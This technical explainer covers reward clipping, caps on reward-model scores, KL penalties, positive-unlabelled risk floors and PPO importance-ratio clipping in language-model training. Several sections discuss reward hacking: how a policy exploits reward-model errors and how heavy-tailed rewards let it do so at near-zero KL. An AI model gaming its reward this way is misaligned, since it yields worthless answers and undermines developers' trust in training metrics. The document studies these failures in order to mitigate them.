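Pop-Art is an alternative to capping that leaves the rewards alone and rescales the targets, the estimates of future points that the network learns to predict. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets and trains the network on (target − μ)/σ. Whenever μ or σ changes, it also adjusts the network's last layer so that every prediction in points stays the same. Suppose μ is 0, σ is 10 and the network outputs 2, which means 20 points. If a big reward raised σ to 40, the same output would mean 80 points. Pop-Art therefore divides the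 last layer's weights by 4, so the output becomes 0.5 and still means 20 points.

Pop-Art applies the same shift and scale to every action in a game, so eating a ghost is still worth many times as much as eating a pellet. It also controlled the size of the updates better than clipping did. Across most of the 57 games, the size of the typical gradient varied more than a millionfold with raw rewards, nearly ten-thousandfold with clipped rewards and less than a hundredfold with Pop-Art.

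Removing the clipping did not improve scores in every game. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games, with a mean gain of 34% and a median gain of 0.4%. The Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and scored more. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the valuable mothership quickly and advance to the next level, but the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that this was partly because both agents planned only a dozen or so seconds ahead. In that game, the bias from clipping offset the bias from short-sighted planning. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) makes the more general point that counting rewards regardless of size suits the way many Atari games are designed.

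Clipping also matters less when another method controls the scale. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on all 57 games. With Pop-Art controlling the scale, the agent's median score was 110% of a human's with clipped rewards and 101% with raw ones. Without Pop-Art, it was about 60% with clipped rewards and nearly zero with raw ones.

*Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that researchers who used unclipped Atari rewards mostly preferred squashing functions, which compress large values without making them all equal. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still clips rewards to −1, 0 or 1 for training, but it reports the raw game score. Atari researchers can use that score to see when clipping has led to worse play, but a developer training a chatbot usually has no true score to check against.

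### How a cap reverses a preference

Suppose action A causes harm of size 1 half the time, and action B causes harm of size 100 a tenth of the time. Their average harms are 0.5 and 10. If the software caps each recorded harm at 1, the averages become 0.5 and 0.1, so training pushes the model toward B, which does twenty times as much harm on average.

More data would not correct this, because 0.5 and 0.1 are the exact averages of the capped costs. A chart of those costs would show an 80% improvement as the policy moved from A to B, while the true cost rose from 0.5 to 10.

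With a cap c between 1 and 100, B's average is 0.1c, so raising the cap helps only if the new cap is above 5. Below 5, training still favors B. Rarer harms need higher caps. If B's harm were 10,000 and happened once in 1,000 times, B's true average would still be 10, but the cap would have to exceed 500 before training favored A.

### Limiting the score from a reward model

The argument for caps is strongest when the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. The model scores each answer, and the predicted probability that people prefer the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function.

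A reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from, and training pushes the policy toward the answers that score highest. Some of these answers deserve their scores, but others exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Scores that are too low do less damage, because the policy learns to avoid those answers.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared ways of limiting the score. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with a reward model whose accuracy on test pairs was about 70%. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before PPO. The win rates below are adjusted for length and come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of prompts.

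| Reward used in training | Win rate after one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid of the score minus a reference score | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled to 0–1 by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the score minus a reference score | 70.8% |

With the raw score, the reward kept rising while the answers became almost worthless. Clipping around the running mean also failed, probably because the upper limit rose with the mean as the policy found ways to raise its scores. A fixed ceiling helped: when Fu and colleagues capped every score at a set value, lower caps led to lower rewards and higher win rates.

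Fu and colleagues propose the method in the last row, Preference as Reward (PAR). The reference score is the reward model's score for an answer from the starting model, so the PAR reward is the predicted chance that people would prefer the new answer to that one. The reward starts near 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest, and the curve flattens as the reward approaches 1, so the policy learns quickly at first and then gains little from even higher scores.

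PAR may make training more stable as well as limit the effect of unreliable extreme scores. Fu and colleagues suggest that large rewards make it hard for PPO's critic to learn, and that the critic's errors then destabilize the policy. They found a smaller benefit with GRPO, which has no critic. That supports their explanation, but GRPO's division also limits every advantage, to at most 2 in groups of five, which may be another reason the cap helped less.

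In a second set of experiments, on a different dataset, PPO with raw scores eventually failed on three of four models. With Gemma2-9B, the win rate fell to zero, while PAR remained stable. Qwen3-4B improved gradually with either reward. Two of the researchers judged 200 answers from PAR training and preferred the policy's answer about 70% of the time, close to the automated judge's 68.5%. Fu and colleagues say that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer, so the exact point at which a developer stops training matters less.

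### A cap on good scores only

The log-sigmoid reward in the table comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They call an answer "good" if people would prefer it to a reference answer, and they want training to produce answers in proportion to their chance of being good. Since the best policy under a penalty on the KL to the reference multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(R/β), the right reward when β is 1 is the logarithm of the chance that the answer is good:

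reward = log σ(score − reference score).

The log-sigmoid reward is nearly the same as the score difference when an answer scores far below the reference, so very bad answers still get much lower rewards than slightly bad ones. Above the reference, the reward levels off at zero. Wang and colleagues compare two answers with a 99% and a 99.9% chance of beating the reference. Training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about ten. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is only 1.01, which is more sensible because a reward model can hardly tell such answers apart.

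The transformation also makes training favour balanced answers when a developer adds several rewards. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another has a 99% chance on helpfulness and 45% on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same total, but after the transformation, training favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8. Being more helpful than the reference can add at most log 2, or 0.69, to the reward, so it can't cancel a large penalty for harm.

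Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model and found that the transformed reward beat the raw one at every KL divergence they compared. The resulting policies also relied less on shortcuts that the reward model scored highly, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

Subtracting a reference for each prompt was essential because a reward model trained on comparisons learns only differences between answers to the same prompt. A score of 3 can therefore be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. When Wang and colleagues applied the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference, the results were worse than with the raw score. A fixed ceiling has the same problem, although Fu and colleagues found that using one helped.

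### Errors that a KL penalty cannot contain

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty alone can fail to prevent reward hacking, even though exploiting a rare mistake requires the policy to move away from its reference model. The paper writes the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. Whether the penalty works depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−λt) for every λ > 0.

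Kwa and colleagues proved that if the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference model is arbitrarily close to zero. It does this by very occasionally producing outputs with enormous scores. If those scores come from errors in the measured reward, and true values are light-tailed, the policy is almost no better than the reference model.

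In each row of the next table, the policy produces outputs that score above t with probability 10/t, which raises its average reward by about 10. Under the reference model, the probability of such a score is e^(−t) in the light-tailed case and e^(−√t) in the heavy-tailed case.

| Score exceeded (t) | How often the policy exceeds it | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.092 |
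| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10.0 | 0.0099 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 10.0 | 0.0010 |

With a light tail, the extra reward always requires a KL of about 10. With a heavy tail, the KL can be close to zero, so a chart of it would show a policy that had barely changed. A cap removes the incentive because, if no score can exceed 100, the policy in the first row gains at most 0.1 and the one in the last row at most 0.00001.

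The cap must apply to each score before averaging. Kwa and colleagues note that capping the average reward instead makes matters worse, because a policy can reach the cap through a few enormous scores and can then improve its objective only by reducing its KL divergence. With a floor on noisy readings, it was better to average first because ordinary noise averages out, whereas a single false score of a million can dominate any average.

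Real reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues scored thousands of random and model-written texts with two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 and gained less than 0.03 in reward. However, both reward models were small (at most 7 billion parameters), and rewards from other sources, such as money earned or users gained, could have much heavier tails.

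Developers can change the penalty instead of the reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which increases much faster when a policy makes a very rare output more common. For the heavy-tailed policies in the table, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 86 in the first row and about 10,000 in the last. The paper proves that a fixed limit on this divergence also limits the average reward for a broad class of tails that includes e^(−√t). Because this method doesn't change the scores, a truly extreme outcome still counts in full.

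### Telling a false extreme from a real one

A cap is useful only if extreme scores are mostly errors. Suppose a grader wrongly gives a harm score of 100 to one harmless answer in 1,000. If one answer in ten really does deserve a 100, then about 99% of these scores are correct, and capping them at 1 hides nearly all of the harm. If only one answer in 100,000 deserves a 100, about 1% of these scores are correct. The true harm then averages about 1, so a cap of 1 is nearly right on average. Even then, having a person check the answers would work better than the cap, because the person could separate the few very harmful answers from the many harmless ones, while the cap scores them all as 1.

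Reward hacking produces scores that are too high, while severe harm should produce very low scores, so a developer can cap high scores without limiting low ones. The table applies several limits to actions A and B from the earlier example, with a reward of 0 when no harm occurs and a reference score of 0.

| Reward used | Average for A | Average for B | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | −0.5 | −10 | A |
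| Clipped to between −1 and 1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | B |
| Ceiling of 1, no lower limit | −0.5 | −10 | A |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 0.38 | 0.45 | B |
| Log-sigmoid | −1.0 | −10.6 | A |

PAR leads to the wrong choice because a sigmoid is flat at both ends. It gives a reward of 0.27 for a harm of size 1 and almost 0 for a harm of size 100, so the second harm is scored as only slightly worse. The log-sigmoid preserves the large difference between them.

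In Fu and colleagues' experiment, however, PAR did much better than the log-sigmoid. If an unstable critic caused the reward hacking, the log-sigmoid's unlimited penalties could explain its lower win rate. A developer may then have to choose between stable training and sensitivity to severe harm. Neither experiment used harms of known severity, so they can't show how much sensitivity is lost at the bottom of the scale.

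### Training a detector without confirmed harmless examples

The best case for floors is in a different kind of training, called positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier on known positives and unlabelled data. For example, a developer who wants to detect misuse of a model might have a file of known bad cases (the "positives") and a large sample of unlabelled traffic, which is mostly harmless but includes some misuse. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions content moderation as one area where reliable labels are expensive.

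The developer wants to minimize the risk, which is the detector's average loss on new messages. For simplicity, let the loss be 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. If s is the share of misuse in the traffic, then

risk = s × (loss on misuse) + (1 − s) × (loss on harmless messages).

The second part seems to require labelled harmless messages, but the developer can get it by subtraction. Define three averages that need no such labels:

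- B₁ is the loss on the known bad cases, with "misuse" as the right answer.
- B₀ is the loss on the same cases if "harmless" were the right answer.
- T₀ is the loss on the traffic if "harmless" were always the right answer.

Since a share s of the traffic is misuse, T₀ equals s·B₀ plus (1 − s) times the loss on harmless messages, apart from sampling error. Rearranging gives an unbiased estimate:

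estimated risk = s·B₁ + (T₀ − s·B₀).

The term in brackets can be negative, even though the loss it estimates can't be. Suppose 10% of the traffic is misuse. One detector has learned a general rule that catches 80% of misuse and wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages. Another is so flexible that it has memorized the training data, and it flags every known case of misuse and nothing else.

| Detector | B₁ | B₀ | T₀ | Estimated risk | True risk |
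|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Memorized | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

The memorizing detector would miss all new misuse, yet it has the lower estimated risk. If the loss has no upper limit, the estimate could fall indefinitely. The formula is unbiased for any detector chosen before seeing the data, but training chooses the detector with the lowest estimate, so it tends to pick one whose estimate is too low. Reward hacking results from the same kind of selection, except that training looks for the highest estimated reward and so tends to pick behaviour whose reward is overestimated.

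### Using the negative value as a signal

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, proposed a floor for the term in brackets:

estimated risk = s·B₁ + max(0, T₀ − s·B₀).

The memorizing detector now has an estimated risk of 0 instead of −0.10. This is still too low, but training can no longer lower the estimate by pushing the term further below zero.

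The floor alone would not discourage memorization, since 0 is the lowest value the new estimate can take. The training algorithm therefore computes the term on each small batch of data and makes an ordinary update only if the result is zero or more. If the result is negative, it reverses direction and changes the parameters to raise the term. The impossible negative value correctly indicates that the detector has begun to memorize, and raising the term undoes some of that memorization.

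The floor's bias also partly cancels the error from memorization, because memorization makes the estimated risk too low and a floor can only raise it. A floor on noisy rewards, by contrast, makes training favour unreliable answers.

For a fixed detector, the bias disappears quickly as the data grow. Let a be the true value of the term in brackets, n the number of known bad cases and m the number of traffic messages. With losses between 0 and 1, the bias is at most

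s·exp(−2a² / (s²/n + 1/m)).

For the general rule in the table, a is 0.045. With 100 known cases and 1,000 traffic messages, the bias is at most 0.0025. Ten times as much data lowers this bound to about 10⁻¹⁷. The bound is useful only if a is well above zero, because noise then rarely makes the estimate negative. A detector that almost never flags harmless messages has a much smaller a, so it needs more data. Flooring each small batch separately gives a larger bias than flooring the total. Kiryo and colleagues allow for this with an optional setting that tolerates slightly negative values in a batch.

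They also proved that the floored estimate converges as fast as the unbiased one, and that it has a smaller mean squared error under certain conditions, one of which is having far more unlabelled data than known positives.

In one experiment, a network with nearly 80,000 parameters was trained to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled ones. With the unbiased estimate, the risk on the training data fell below zero while the risk on new digits rose. With the floor, the risk on new digits stayed low. Larger tests used deep networks on four datasets of images, text and numerical features, with 1,000 labelled positives each. The unbiased method overfitted on all four, and the floor prevented it. On three of them, the floored method beat ordinary training with the same positives and a few hundred labelled negatives.

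The method assumes that the developer knows s. When Kiryo and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong values, understating s did more damage than overstating it. On some datasets, a value 10% too high gave the best detector. Kiryo and colleagues suggest that the extra bias further reduced the overfitting that the unbiased estimate encourages.

### When the data cause the negative value

Other methods that estimate a risk by subtraction have the same problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues found it when extending positive-unlabelled learning to several classes, and added a similar correction. *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which annotators only say whether the right label is in a random set of m labels. The unbiased risk estimate is m times an average over the "yes" answers minus m − 1 times an average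 over the "no" answers, so it can be negative. Su and colleagues tested both a floor and an absolute value as corrections. Minimizing the absolute value pushes a negative estimate up towards zero, much like the reversed step in Kiryo and colleagues' algorithm. The corrections made training more robust when the unbiased estimate was unstable.

A recent comparison makes setting negative losses to zero look less important for positive-unlabelled learning itself. In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 methods and found that none was best in every case. They also found that many earlier comparisons used data that violated an assumption behind the formula.

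The formula assumes that the traffic still contains its full share of misuse. But developers may collect their known bad cases from that traffic and move them to a separate file. If 10% of the traffic was misuse and the developer removed half of those cases, only 5.3% of the remaining traffic is misuse, but the formula still subtracts 10%. Even a perfect detector, with a true risk of zero, then gets an estimated risk of 0.053 − 0.10, or about −0.047. A floor at zero would turn this into what looks like a perfect score and hide the fault in the data.

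The correction is to include the known bad cases when calculating the loss on the traffic. Wang, Wu and colleagues measured accuracy with and without it. They chose settings using only positive and unlabelled data, as a developer would have to. The two CIFAR-10 rows divide the same images into positives and negatives in different ways.

| Dataset | Unbiased | Floored | Unbiased, data corrected | Floored, data corrected |
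|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first grouping | 80.2% | 82.0% | 85.9% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10, second grouping | 66.2% | 74.3% | 77.2% | 77.7% |
| ImageNette | 71.1% | 75.6% | 75.0% | 76.5% |

Before the correction, the floored method was ahead by 1.8 to 8.1 percentage points. Afterwards, the results ranged from a 0.4-point lead for the unbiased method to a 1.5-point lead for the floored one. Much of the floor's advantage in these tests came from compensating for the missing positives. The unbiased method probably also benefited because Wang, Wu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best validation score, which can come from before the worst overfitting. Correcting the data improved the unbiased method by more than the floor did on two of the three datasets, and by nearly as much on the third. A developer who sees a negative risk should therefore check how the known cases were collected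 before relying on a floor.

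## Clipped policy updates and truncated importance weights

Training programs can also cap the weight they give each piece of data. Generating text is slow, so these programs often learn from text that an older, slightly different policy wrote. They correct for the difference by weighting each output by the importance ratio w, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. If the current policy is three times as likely to write an answer as the older one was, that answer appears in the data a third as often as it should, on average, so each copy counts three times. This weighting gives an unbiased estimate of any average under the current policy, provided that the older policy could have produced every output the current one might.

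Zhang explains that the lag is hard to avoid when developers train agents, because tasks last minutes, include calls to outside tools and finish at unpredictable times. Each text therefore lags by a different number of updates. The inference engine (the software that generates text) also adds the small differences in probability mentioned earlier.

The ratio for a whole text is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences multiply. In the next table, the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, so about two-thirds of the token ratios are within 5% of 1.

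| Tokens | Median ratio for the text | Standard deviation of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 3.3 |
| 4,000 | 0.0067 | 148 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000037 | 270,000 |

The average ratio is 1 in every row. At 10,000 tokens, almost every text has a ratio near zero, and a rare text has one so large that it outweighs all the others. PPO and GRPO avoid this by giving each token its own ratio and limiting the effect of large ratios on the update. The per-token ratio ignores the effect of the lag on earlier tokens.

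### How truncation can hide harm

Suppose a harmful action costs 100 and every other action costs nothing. The older policy took the harmful action 1% of the time, and the current policy takes it 20% of the time. The true expected cost is now 20, and the action's importance ratio is also 20. The estimate from the old data depends on what the software does with that ratio:

| Treatment of the ratio | Calculation | Estimated cost |
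|---|---|---|
| Use it unchanged | 0.01 × 20 × 100 | 20 |
| Truncate it to 2 | 0.01 × 2 × 100 | 2 |
| Ignore all ratios | 0.01 × 1 × 100 | 1 |
| Discard samples with ratios above 2 | 0 | 0 |

With truncation at 2, the estimated cost is 2 for every policy that takes the harmful action at least 2% of the time, including one that always takes it, and more data would not fix this.

The effect on training depends on how the software handles the truncated weight. If it treats the weight as a constant, it still pushes the policy away from the harmful action, but a tenth as hard as it should. If it differentiates the truncated estimate, it doesn't push the policy away at all, because a small change in the action's probability leaves the weight at 2.

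Truncation can still give the better estimate when data are scarce. It reduces the standard deviation of one sample's contribution from 199 to 19.9, but introduces a bias of 18. The truncated estimate has the smaller mean squared error with fewer than 121 samples, after which the bias makes it worse.

### PPO's clipped objective

PPO uses a different kind of limit. For a token with advantage A, it tries to raise

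min(w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where clip(·) moves a ratio outside the range to the nearest edge. The usual ε is 0.2, so the range is 0.8 to 1.2. GRPO uses the same formula. There are four ways for a ratio to be outside the range:

| Advantage | Ratio | w·A | Clipped value | PPO uses | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Zero |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Not clipped |
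| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Not clipped |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | Zero |

PPO's gradient is zero when the policy has moved past the clipping limit in the direction the advantage favours. If the policy has moved past the limit in the opposite direction, PPO keeps the gradient that would bring it back. Because PPO takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values, its objective can understate an improvement relative to the unclipped estimate but never overstate one.

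This makes PPO safer than truncation in the harmful-action example. The action has a negative advantage and a ratio of 20, so PPO pushes against it with the full weight of 20. But nothing limits the weight in that case, so one token with a huge ratio can dominate an update. Some programs, including verl, therefore add a second limit for negative advantages, often at a ratio of 3. Beyond that limit the gradient is zero, so these programs would not push against the harmful action at all.

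*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that clipping removes the incentive to move a token's ratio further but does not strictly limit how far it can move. One large step can overshoot the clipping range, and updates for other tokens can also move the ratio because all tokens share the same parameters.

The range also moves with each new batch of data, so clipping slows a large change in the policy but doesn't prevent it. If a policy produces a harmful token 10% of the time, PPO stops lowering that probability once it falls below 8%. The next batch comes from the new policy, so the limit falls to 6.4%. At that rate, the probability falls below 0.1% after about 21 batches.

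### Clipping depends on how often data are reused

At the first update after the policy generates a batch, the current policy is still the one that generated the data. If the same software computes both probabilities in the same way, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. A program that uses each batch for only one update therefore has no clipping bias.

Many programs instead split a batch into several parts and update the policy after each one, so every part after the first was generated by an older policy than the one being updated. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with one, two or four updates per batch. More updates raised the reward on the training problems but improved average accuracy on the mathematics tests by less than 1%. The share of problems solved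 at least once in 64 attempts fell.

### Effects on the variety of outputs

More updates also changed the policy's entropy faster. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is zero when the policy puts all its probability on one token, and a policy with very low entropy rarely samples any others.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) showed that PPO's two limits push entropy in opposite directions. Suppose one token has a probability of 90%, another has 1%, and the limits are 20% above and below those values. Once the rare token reaches its upper limit of 1.2%, PPO's objective gives no further incentive to raise it. The common token can't reach its upper limit, which would be 108%. The upper limit therefore holds back rare tokens and lowers entropy. The lower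 limit stops PPO from pushing the rare token below 0.8%, which keeps entropy higher.

The proof assumes a simplified model of training and requires one token to have most of the probability. Language models commonly meet the second condition. Park and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on grade-school mathematics, and one token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. In a randomly initialized model, whose token probabilities are nearly equal, clipping had little effect on entropy.

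They also tested the two limits separately in a real training step. After one ordinary update, they made four identical copies of the model and optimizer state, and varied only which limits applied to each copy's second update. The upper limit lowered entropy by two to three times as much as the lower limit raised it. This is strong evidence that clipping itself causes the change in entropy, although the test covers only a single step.

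Longer runs show whether the change matters. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each setting and averaged the results over four sets of mathematics problems:

| Limits | Solved in at least one of 32 attempts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| Upper limit only | 50.2% | 35.6% |
| Lower limit only | 58.5% | 38.2% |

Removing the upper limit helped the model find more solutions without making a typical attempt more accurate. Developers can get part of this benefit by raising the limit instead. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, raising it from 1.2 to 1.28 stopped entropy from falling. A higher limit still biases the update against rare tokens, but less strongly.

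Low entropy can also mislead people who use a model's probabilities to judge its confidence. Jin and colleagues found that training raised the probabilities of both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap between them. The effect was worse in runs where entropy fell further. Clipping is only one cause of low entropy, since rewarding correct answers also concentrates probability on fewer outputs.

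### Gains from random rewards

If clipping favours outputs that are already common, it might change a policy even when the rewards contain no information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) uses this idea to explain why GRPO training improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B even when each answer received a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

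Random rewards give both right and wrong answers an average advantage of zero, so the unclipped gradient also averages zero. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping adds a small but consistent push towards habits from the model's earlier training. One habit was writing Python code while working on a problem, even though the model could not run it. Before training with random rewards, answers with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for those without it. That training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to as much as 95.6%.

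The habit affects this model's accuracy, which rose to 64.4% without any training when Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python". The same opening reduced the accuracy of the Llama and OLMo models they tested, which also gained little or nothing from random rewards.

The evidence that clipping caused the habit to spread is weaker. Shao and colleagues removed clipping by switching it off, using larger parts of each batch, or generating smaller batches. None of the three methods gave a reliable improvement, but the unclipped runs were unstable and some improved by chance. In the abstract of the first version, from June 2025, Shao and colleagues left the mechanism to future work, but in the February 2026 revision they give clipping as the explanation.

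Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and disagreed. In their runs with the same model, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That calculation does not settle the question, because it compares the typical sizes of the two parts rather than their averages. Under random rewards, the larger part points in random directions and mostly cancels over many updates. A part one-seventeenth as large could still matter if it always pointed the same way. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence, because they show that clipping isn't necessary for a gain.

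Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models benefit from random rewards because they write fewer wrong answers for those rewards to reinforce. This can explain why training disrupts a strong model less, but not why the model should improve on average, because random rewards make right answers more likely and less likely equally often, however accurate the model is.

Another possibility is that the model's training data included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested Qwen on newly generated problems and found that only correct rewards gave consistent gains. Shao and colleagues' results on the 2025 AIME, whose problems postdate the models' training data, also fit this explanation. Their weak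 and spurious rewards changed accuracy there by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

But memorized answers can't explain every case. Mao and colleagues used newly generated arithmetic problems to train copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its original training. One copy started at 13.5% accuracy. When it was trained with random rewards, four of eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%, and the average gain was 26.8 points. Clipping is an unlikely cause, because at least one token left the clipping range in only 1,057 of 434,000 updates in their main experiments.

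In another experiment, two copies of the model received the same answers and the same random rewards. The copy from later in training gained 13.7 points on average, and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since the rewarded answers were identical, their quality can't explain the difference.

The prompts also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never exceeded 23%. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) predicts that random rewards strengthen likely answers when all prompts concern one subject, but cause a model to lose abilities when the prompts are varied.

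A model can even improve on average with no bias in the gradient. Mao and colleagues point out that random parameter changes can affect behaviour unevenly. Suppose a model answers correctly 13.5% of the time, and training randomly raises or lowers its log-odds of a correct answer by 2. Its accuracy becomes either 53.6% or 2.1%, averaging 27.8%. This would produce a few very successful runs and many poor ones, much like in their experiments. For a model that started well above 50%, the same random changes would lower average accuracy.

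*Checking the Checkers* concludes that the cause is still unknown, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The effect of clipping on entropy is much better established than its effect on accuracy. Whatever the cause, a rising test score is weak evidence that the model learned anything from a new reward. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers also train with a meaningless reward and check whether the score rises anyway.

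### Why developers keep the limits

Without a limit on importance ratios, a few extreme values can ruin a training run. Chen and colleagues used random rewards and no clipping to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in the first 100 steps, but at around step 150 the gradients became enormous and accuracy fell sharply.

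Park and colleagues also found that removing either limit made accuracy vary more between runs. The standard deviation of average MATH-500 accuracy across the three runs rose from 2 points with both limits to at least 11 points with either one removed. A developer who can do only one run might reasonably keep both limits and accept the bias in exchange for a more predictable result.

Clipping matters less when the data are fresh. When Jin and colleagues removed it and made few updates per batch, training remained stable. That version had the second-highest average accuracy on both mathematics and other tasks among the five clipping settings they tested. The risk therefore comes from old data, so using each batch fewer times reduces both the need for clipping and the bias it causes.

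Some truncated weights also have a known target. V-trace, which Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues introduced in *IMPALA* (2018), estimates the future reward that a policy can expect, using data from older copies. It truncates each ratio at a limit c. Espeholt and colleagues proved that, in the simple case where the software stores a separate estimate for each situation, the result converges to the correct value for a policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to

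min(c × older policy's probability, current policy's probability).

In the harmful-action example with c = 2, these numbers are 0.02 for the harmful action and 0.8 for everything else. V-trace therefore gives a cost of 2.4, which is correct for a policy that takes the harmful action 2.4% of the time. Raising c to 20 would make the current policy the target. A developer who knows the target can calculate how far it is from the current policy, but one who sees only the estimate would still mistake a cost of 20 for 2.4.

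### When the trainer and the inference engine disagree

PPO's ratio can leave out the difference between the trainer and the inference engine. Suppose the engine chose a token with a probability of 0.50, but the trainer calculates 0.55 from the same parameters. Many programs recompute the old probabilities with the trainer, so the ratio at the first update is 0.55/0.55, or 1. This makes it look as if nothing needs correcting, although the true ratio is 0.55/0.50, or 1.1.

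Using the engine's probability in PPO's ratio would include the difference, but it would also use up half of the allowed increase before training had changed anything. Tokens with larger discrepancies could start outside the range. Many developers therefore keep the two corrections separate:

current trainer / engine = (current trainer / old trainer) × (old trainer / engine).

PPO clips the first factor. The software truncates the second, often at 2, and uses it as a fixed weight. This method, called truncated importance sampling, introduces the same bias as truncating any other weight, but the bias is small if the two programs nearly agree.

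Some programs discard tokens or whole answers with extreme ratios instead. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers discarded an answer only if it had a negative advantage and the current policy had become much less likely to write it. This rule would keep the harmful action in the example, because the current policy has become more likely to take it. A rule that discards every large ratio would remove that action.

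A better solution is to make the training and inference programs' probabilities agree. Qi, Liu and colleagues argued in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) that much of the disagreement comes from rounding in the BF16 number format. FP16 also uses 16 bits but is eight times as precise, and switching both programs to it made the mismatch much smaller. More precise arithmetic adds no bias, but it can't correct for text generated by an older copy of the policy.

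### Methods without importance weights

Zhang's KL-Regularized Policy Optimization (KLPO) avoids importance weights by turning the update into a regression problem. It starts from the policy that generated the data, called the sampler, and looks for a new policy that earns more reward without moving too far from it. The best such policy satisfies

β·log(new probability / sampler's probability) = reward − c

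for every output, where β sets the strength of the KL penalty and c is a constant for each prompt. KLPO adjusts the policy to make the two sides as nearly equal as possible, measured by squared error. It uses the logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of 20 becomes about 3, and the software has no extreme weight to clip.

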